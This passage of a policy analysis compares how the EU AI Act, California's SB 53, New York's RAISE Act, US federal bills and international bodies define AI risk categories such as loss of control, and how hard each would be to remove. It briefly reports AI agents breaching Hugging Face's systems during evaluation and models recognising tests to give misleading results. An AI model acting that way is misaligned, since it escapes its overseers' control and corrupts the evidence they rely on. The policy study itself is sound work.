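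If the code dropped one of its four named risks, the Act would still require companies to assess systemic risks. But if the dropped risk were loss of control, a company could more easily argue that it was too speculative to count. The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and companies that don't sign have to show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other way.

### The delay of 2026

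In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act through a package called the digital omnibus. It argued that companies could not reasonably comply with the high-risk rules in August 2026 because the technical standards were late. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

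The new law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate will start in August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for the eight areas in Annex III are otherwise unchanged, and that the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026.

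Legislators also added to the harms the Act recognises. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The omnibus also restricts AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

Parliament said the omnibus would help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Parliament and Raposo disagree about whether the high-risk rules are sensible, but both indicate that the rules survived.

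The Act still recognises the same high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, but the delay suspended the practical effect of that recognition. Some of the loss will probably be permanent, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply eventually. The delay gives companies 16 more months to sell hiring or credit software that may never have to meet the new rules.

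Repeated delays could do more damage. EPA argues that withdrawing its limits on PFAS takes no protection away from anyone, because utilities don't yet have to meet them. A future European government could make the same argument about Annex III at any time before December 2027. The conditions in Article 7 would not prevent Annex III from being withdrawn, because they restrict the Commission's delegated power, not laws passed by the Parliament and Council. But the Commission would have to propose the bill first, and the Council normally needs a qualified majority, so a change of government in one country would not be enough.

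### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

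The statute defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
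- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than the EU's idea of systemic risk. It would not cover a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants or one that gradually persuaded a country to distrust its elections. It also combines a hazard with a measure of risk, because SB 53 requires a company to deal with a hazard such as evasion of control only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster of the stated size. Companies make that judgement first, so one that wanted to ignore loss of control could conclude that its models pose no material risk of it.

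SB 53 makes it harder for companies to drop a category quietly. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's removal of its persuasion category in 2025 would not have broken this rule, because OpenAI announced the change and gave reasons. The statute also does not name persuasion as a risk.

From 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, taking account of new technology, scientific literature and accepted standards. These definitions determine whom the law applies to, and the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The legislature can change that definition by a simple majority with the governor's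 signature, whereas amending Proposition 65 requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

Leaving catastrophic risk out of the review makes the definition a little more rigid. If researchers found a new way for a model to cause mass casualties, no agency would have a duty to suggest adding it. But an annual review would let companies lobby every year for a narrower definition. Since the department cannot change anything itself, the benefit of including the definition in the review seems greater than the danger.

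### New York's amended act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version forbade developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement.

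Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, and the amendments became law in March 2026. The amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and adds evasion of control as a named danger. But legislators also weakened the act's requirements by dropping the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

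New York's amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. It also sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the first major federal proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

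CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report that compares state and international rules, finds that the states' most ambitious bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Matching industry practice probably helps the risk categories named in these laws survive, because large developers already test for most of them and would gain little from their removal. It also means the laws require the least in areas where companies are most reluctant to act.

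### State laws that refer to NIST

Montana's 2025 law on the "right to compute" requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that considers the latest version of NIST's framework or another recognised standard. Like Texas's law, it would therefore incorporate any edits to NIST's guidance that the White House orders.

Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, also referred to the latest version of the framework. The state postponed the law and then moved to replace it, so the reference may never have had much effect.

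These references are weaker than the vaccine laws that automatically adopted ACIP's recommendations. A Montana utility has to consider NIST's guidance but doesn't have to follow it, and it can use an international standard instead. If NIST removed its material on fairness, the utility could stop considering fairness, but it could also continue.

SB 53 depends on NIST even less. It requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but it doesn't name a specific document. California can accept a federal system for reporting safety incidents in place of its own only while the federal system is at least substantially equivalent, and must withdraw its acceptance if that changes. The state can therefore use federal work without having to follow if the federal government later weakens it.

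### The main safety bill in Congress

The most serious threat to the state laws is that Congress will override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so supporters of preemption still need an act of Congress.

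Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override all three state frontier laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal system, but argued that Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

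In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the part about advanced models. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to pay for annual audits. The largest would also need continuous assessment by an independent, government-licensed organisation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would define catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, and it covers any assistance "that is not publicly available", whereas California requires expert-level assistance. The definition would be part of the statute, so officials could not change it.

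An under secretary of commerce could, however, reduce the number of models the bill covers by raising the 10²⁶ threshold through regulation, but could not lower it. Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a dangerous model today, and better methods later cut that by a factor of ten. A model with the same abilities would then take 3 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law. The bill tells the under secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the threshold. That instruction makes little sense if the official can only raise the threshold, because efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

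The independent assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the terms of the 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, weighing benefits against risk is risk management, and here it would be part of the test of whether a model is safe enough. An assessor impressed by a model's benefits could approve it without denying that it might help someone build a weapon.

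The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. An assessor who found an imminent risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act.

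### What preemption would do to the state laws

In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

Two reasonable arguments for this are that companies would have one set of rules and that the federal government knows more than any state about weapons and foreign hackers. But the argument about conflicting rules is weaker than it sounds, because New York deliberately copied most of California's law.

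Preemption would also replace three separate records of the same dangers with one, at least while the federal law lasted. Today a hostile federal government cannot change the state definitions, and companies that want weaker ones have to persuade each legislature separately. Under the FRONTIER Act, the definitions would remain in state law but would no longer require developers to do anything.

The worst case would be a federal law that blocks the state laws but that nobody enforces. This could happen because the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and a new administration could choose someone who saw little danger in AI. EPA has taken a similar position on cars, arguing that states cannot limit their greenhouse gases even though the agency has stopped limiting them.

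The bill has some protection against companies ignoring their duties if the Justice Department loses interest. State attorneys general who opt in would receive safety reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, though they could not write the federal rules or suspend a dangerous model. A similar arrangement would make federal enforcement of tobacco or chemical law more durable.

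### Anthropic's draft and the other proposals

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only after persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. A campaigner quoted in the article objects that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

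The draft would also override the state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim calls this remarkably rigid because only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. The draft therefore addresses some newer hazards more explicitly but makes it harder for the government to act on them.

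Requiring a court's approval is a serious safeguard, because an administration could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked. Critics of the White House's secret testing framework have the same worry. But the FRONTIER Act already limits that danger with expiry dates, a hearing and judicial review. Under Anthropic's approach, people could keep using a dangerous model while a judge heard the case. When a catastrophe is imminent, it seems better for the government to act first and defend its decision quickly afterwards.

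Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a statement in which Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the company's policy ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wants. Mowshowitz replies that the draft was a bad sign even as an opening offer.

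Two other proposals differ on state laws. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 19 November three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers over dangerous models. One of them, Sara Jacobs, described its federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

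| Proposal | Who could stop a dangerous model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft | The federal government | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overrides state frontier laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
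| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government, in an emergency | Lets states adopt stronger protections |

Only the SAFE AI Act would add a federal record of these dangers without disabling the states' records. Its sponsors have not yet published a full text and were still asking experts for advice in November.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's page on the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the bill as pending in committee, where the House sent it on 23 July. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends two days later will lapse.

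## Which designs would protect AI risk categories

A statute protects a risk category only until the legislature changes it, so a record of AI risks that no single government controls would be useful. Two scientific reports already come close to providing one. A treaty, and an agreement that Britain has proposed to the G20 group of large economies, might add to them.

### Four international candidates

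| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | Council of Europe convention | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | 40 experts, whom the UN General Assembly appoints for three years | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Not settled |
| Mandate | Summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks | Report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Agree four principles, starting with human control |
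| Funding | Britain commissioned it and houses the secretariat | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The Council supplies the secretariat; parties from outside it contribute | Not announced |
| Who edits the risks | The experts, under a chair | The 40 members | The parties, all of which must accept an amendment | Not announced |
| Effect of a country's exit | It loses its adviser | Very little, because countries are not members | Its duties end after three to four months | Not announced |

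The governments at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that its independent experts had full discretion over the content, so governments' nominees can advise but cannot veto it. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice listed 30 countries as entitled to nominate someone, and the next edition came out although only 29 had done so. Losing Britain would be more serious, because the secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The British government has already changed the institute's remit once by announcement.

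The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two Americans still sit on the panel because members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations also says the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

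The panel's weak points are its term and its funding. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly may decide at a review due in 2027 whether the panel continues, and the panel received no new budget. In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks only four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. An American boycott would not remove any of those contributions, though the UN's general budget depends heavily on American dues.

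Neither scientific body keeps a standing list of AI risks. In its report, the UN panel covers loss of control, biological misuse and discrimination, but it aims to discuss only some of the most pressing risks. It could therefore leave a risk out of its next annual report without voting to remove it or giving a reason. IARC's carcinogens, by contrast, keep their classification until a working group changes it.

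The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the United States, Britain and Japan among the signatories. The convention will take effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The EU ratified it in May 2026 but is not a Council member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

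The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires parties to ensure that AI respects the prohibition of discrimination, but it does not mention loss of control or biological weapons. Parties have a general duty to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence. A party can also loosen its commitments without leaving, because each party declares how it will deal with private companies and may amend that declaration at any time. The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act, so the convention adds less to the Act than a fully separate commitment would.

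Britain's proposal is much less developed. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called for a Manchester Compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Countries would agree that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These principles clearly cover loss of control and probably cover biological weapons, but they do not mention discrimination.

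Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. The G20 normally works by consensus, so a hostile government could keep a category out of the compact instead of having to remove it later.

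### Testing three categories

Suppose a US administration takes office in January 2029 and wants to drop one of three categories, although the evidence has not changed: loss of control, help with biological weapons, or discrimination. The table estimates what each removal route would take, given current federal records and treaties.

| Removal route | Loss of control | Help with biological weapons | Discrimination |
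|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Hours for a web page, perhaps a year or more for NIST's framework. The statute requires NIST to cover safety but does not name loss of control. | The same. The statute requires NIST to cover security but does not name weapons. | The same, with a greater risk of losing a lawsuit, because the statute names fairness and bias. |
| Repeal of a finding | No time. No agency has made a formal finding about it. | No time. Federal law bans the weapons without any finding about AI. | No time. The duty not to discriminate comes from civil rights statutes. |
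| New reading of the law | Months. NIST could define safety to cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. | Months. NIST could define security as protecting AI systems from attackers, not people from AI. | Months. NIST could define bias as political slant, though its duty to support bias testing would count against this. |
| Change to the deciding body | A day. The commerce secretary can change the federal testing centre's remit by announcement. | A day, by the same means, though security officials would probably object. | Days. The centre does not focus on discrimination, and the president can probably dismiss the commissioners who enforce the law on discrimination at work. |
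| Non-performance | Immediate. Congress has passed no law requiring tests for it. | Immediate for tests of AI models. Prosecutors could still use the criminal law on weapons. | Immediate for federal enforcement, but workers can sue employers themselves. |
| Exit from an agreement | No time. The US belongs to no treaty that names it. | Three months' notice to leave the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which does not mention AI. The criminal law would remain. | Days. The US could disown its signature of the Council of Europe convention by letter, since it never ratified. |

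The estimate for NIST's framework rests on one case, the revision that the White House ordered in 2025 and that NIST had not finished thirteen months later. Even so, the contrast with the endangerment finding is large. No AI category has a formal finding behind it, so a hostile government could avoid the slowest route, which is repealing such a finding.

State laws give two of the categories more protection. California and New York name evasion of control and biological weapons in their statutes, and none of the six routes would let a president remove those definitions. Congress would have to override them, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Neither state's frontier law covers discrimination, so protection for that category depends more on older civil rights laws and on people willing to sue. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases in which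 an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another. Software that screens job applicants often leads to such cases.

In the European Union, discrimination is better protected than loss of control or biological risk. The Commission could take hiring software off the high-risk list only by meeting the AI Act's removal conditions and then waiting three to six months. Only the code of practice lists "loss of control" and "biological" as compulsory risks, and its drafters could revise it in months without meeting any such conditions. New legislation could remove any of the three, and the package that delayed the high-risk rules took about seven months from proposal to final approval.

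Legal protection is also a poor guide to which category a government will attack. Discrimination is the only one of the three named in the federal statute that covers it, yet it is the one the Trump administration has worked hardest to narrow. Help with biological weapons has weak protection in AI law but is probably the most durable category in practice, because officials from both parties treat it as a national security issue.

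### Evidence that companies hold

The history of chemicals and climate is a less reliable guide to AI in some respects, and the differences should change the advice.

The Surgeon General's committee could read thousands of published articles about smoking, but much of the evidence about loss of control is recent and comes from tests that companies run on their own models. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on the incident, its first on a single topic, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

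AI test results are also harder to interpret than most toxicology results. The panel's July report warns that leading AI systems are becoming better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A rat cannot recognise a study and change its behaviour in response, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a sweetener.

A good rule would require developers to hand over relevant test results before the government decides whether to remove a category. If officials could remove a category whenever the published evidence looked thin, companies could get it removed by withholding their results. The government would then publish an evidence file for each category, listing the main studies and incidents, how strong the evidence from each is, who holds any unpublished data and what would change the conclusion. Some details, such as instructions for making a pathogen,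 would have to stay secret, but the file could still record that a test took place and what independent reviewers thought of it.

Such a file would have made the changes at EPA and CDC easier to judge. An official could still ignore the evidence, but a court could compare the official's reasons with the file.

### Hazards that change within months

EPA took fourteen years to revise its assessment of formaldehyde, a chemical that did not change in that time. The UN panel's July report cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times longer between one annual report and the next. In November 2026 the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

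A list that legislators write into a statute could therefore be out of date before it took effect. A decision to remove a category would become outdated just as quickly, because tests showing that this year's models give no useful help with biological weapons are weak evidence about next year's models.

One remedy is to put an expiry date on the removal instead of on the category. The government would name the models it had tested, and the category would return after, say, a year unless new tests supported leaving it out. If the category expired instead, a government hostile to it could get rid of it by doing nothing. This design is slightly more rigid because officials would have to repeat their tests, but that is much easier than proving that no future model could be dangerous.

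### Categories that are broader than substances

Benzene is one molecule, and chemists agree on how to identify it, but definitions of loss of control vary. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. California's law covers only a model that evades control and thereby contributes to a disaster of a stated size. An official could replace the first definition with the second and keep the name, even though the category would no longer include most of what it once covered.

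A broad category also makes it harder to remove a hazard in good faith. Evidence that models no longer resist shutdown would not show that they no longer hide their actions from the people supervising them. If the government had to disprove every part of a broad category at once, it could never correct a mistake in just one part.

Writing the definition into law would help, as would dividing each category into narrower entries, each with its own evidence. The entries for biological weapons might separate help with designing a pathogen from help with producing one. For discrimination, the EU already does much of this by listing uses, such as recruitment.

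### What a removal condition could look like

These differences all favour fixing the conditions for removal over fixing the list. The UN panel's brief suggests how legislators might write such a condition for loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. In the panel's view, all three were present together in the OpenAI incident.

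That warning does not show that all three are necessary. If they are, a government could justify removing the category by showing that developers can reliably prevent any one of them in the most capable models. It would have to publish its evidence, and independent testers would have to reproduce the result. This standard is demanding, but better security or training methods could one day make it possible to meet. Nobody can meet it now, since reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, as the panel reported in July.

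The condition would have to change if researchers found that people could lose control of an AI system without one of the three. In its brief, the panel separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems, and does not predict a severe loss of control.

The panel is less certain about biological weapons. It reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A suitable condition might be that controlled studies find that current models give no meaningful help beyond what people can already get elsewhere. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so its file could cover terrorists but not a state weapons programme.

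### The case for a statute

A statute can stop an agency from acting on a new government's preferences, as when its removal conditions kept power plants on the air toxics list. No voluntary framework for AI gives courts anything as definite to enforce.

The main objection is that legislators would lock in the current understanding of a young field, much as the Delaney clause did with food additives. A law that sets the conditions for removal and lets scientists edit the entries largely avoids this problem, but it cannot protect a category from the legislature.

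### The case for a science body

Scientists can update a record much faster than legislators can. The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, within months of the OpenAI incident, and needed no government's permission.

Critics can reasonably ask how independent such scientists are. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an investigation that found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. A few companies employ or fund many of the world's experts on advanced models, so a panel with no ties to those companies would probably know less about the models.

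Disclosing conflicts of interest seems better than excluding people who have them. The General Assembly's resolution requires panel members to keep declaring their conflicts of interest, but it does not require those declarations to be public, as it does for the panel's donations. Britain urged the panel to publish its procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

If countries wrote their laws to adopt the panel's conclusions automatically, anyone who captured the panel would change the law in all those countries at once, as happened in many American states with the vaccine committee. A duty to consider the panel's findings and explain any departure from them would carry less of this risk.

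### The case for an international commitment

When one country elects a new government, the other parties to a treaty remain bound by it. Under the Council of Europe convention, the new government could not weaken the text for everyone, because an amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it.

But a government that dislikes a category can refuse to join the convention or leave it, and the exit period is much shorter than the Paris Agreement's. An agreement needs to give governments a reason to stay, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions do. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. If members of a future compact shared test results and early warnings only with each other, a government that left would lose access to them. However, outsiders would know less about dangers that can cross their borders.

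### The case for several records

In the test of three categories, the state laws did more than any federal record to protect the loss-of-control category, because a president who removes the federal records cannot also remove the state laws.

The records of AI risks are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose July report repeatedly cites the Safety Report. This overlap is understandable in a small field, but a mistake or scandal in one body could damage both. A third report by many of the same people would help much less than one from a separate group with its own access to models.

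Companies object that several records mean several sets of rules. This is a good argument for a common reporting form, which would save most of the duplicated work, but a weaker one for a single definition that one government can change.

### The case for flexibility

The UN panel writes that AI is moving so fast that any snapshot "requires a commitment to revision". A rigid category could make companies spend years testing for an unimportant danger while neglecting a new one. It could also stop voters from changing policy, which is the entrenchment objection to any durable list.

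Under the current flexible arrangements, an American administration can change most federal records of AI risk without evidence, while a researcher who thinks a category is mistaken has no formal way to get it removed. Fixed conditions for removing a category would make removal harder for the administration and easier for the researcher, provided that anyone could petition and the agency had to answer by a deadline. Six months would be a more sensible limit for AI than the seven years EPA took to decide on saccharin.
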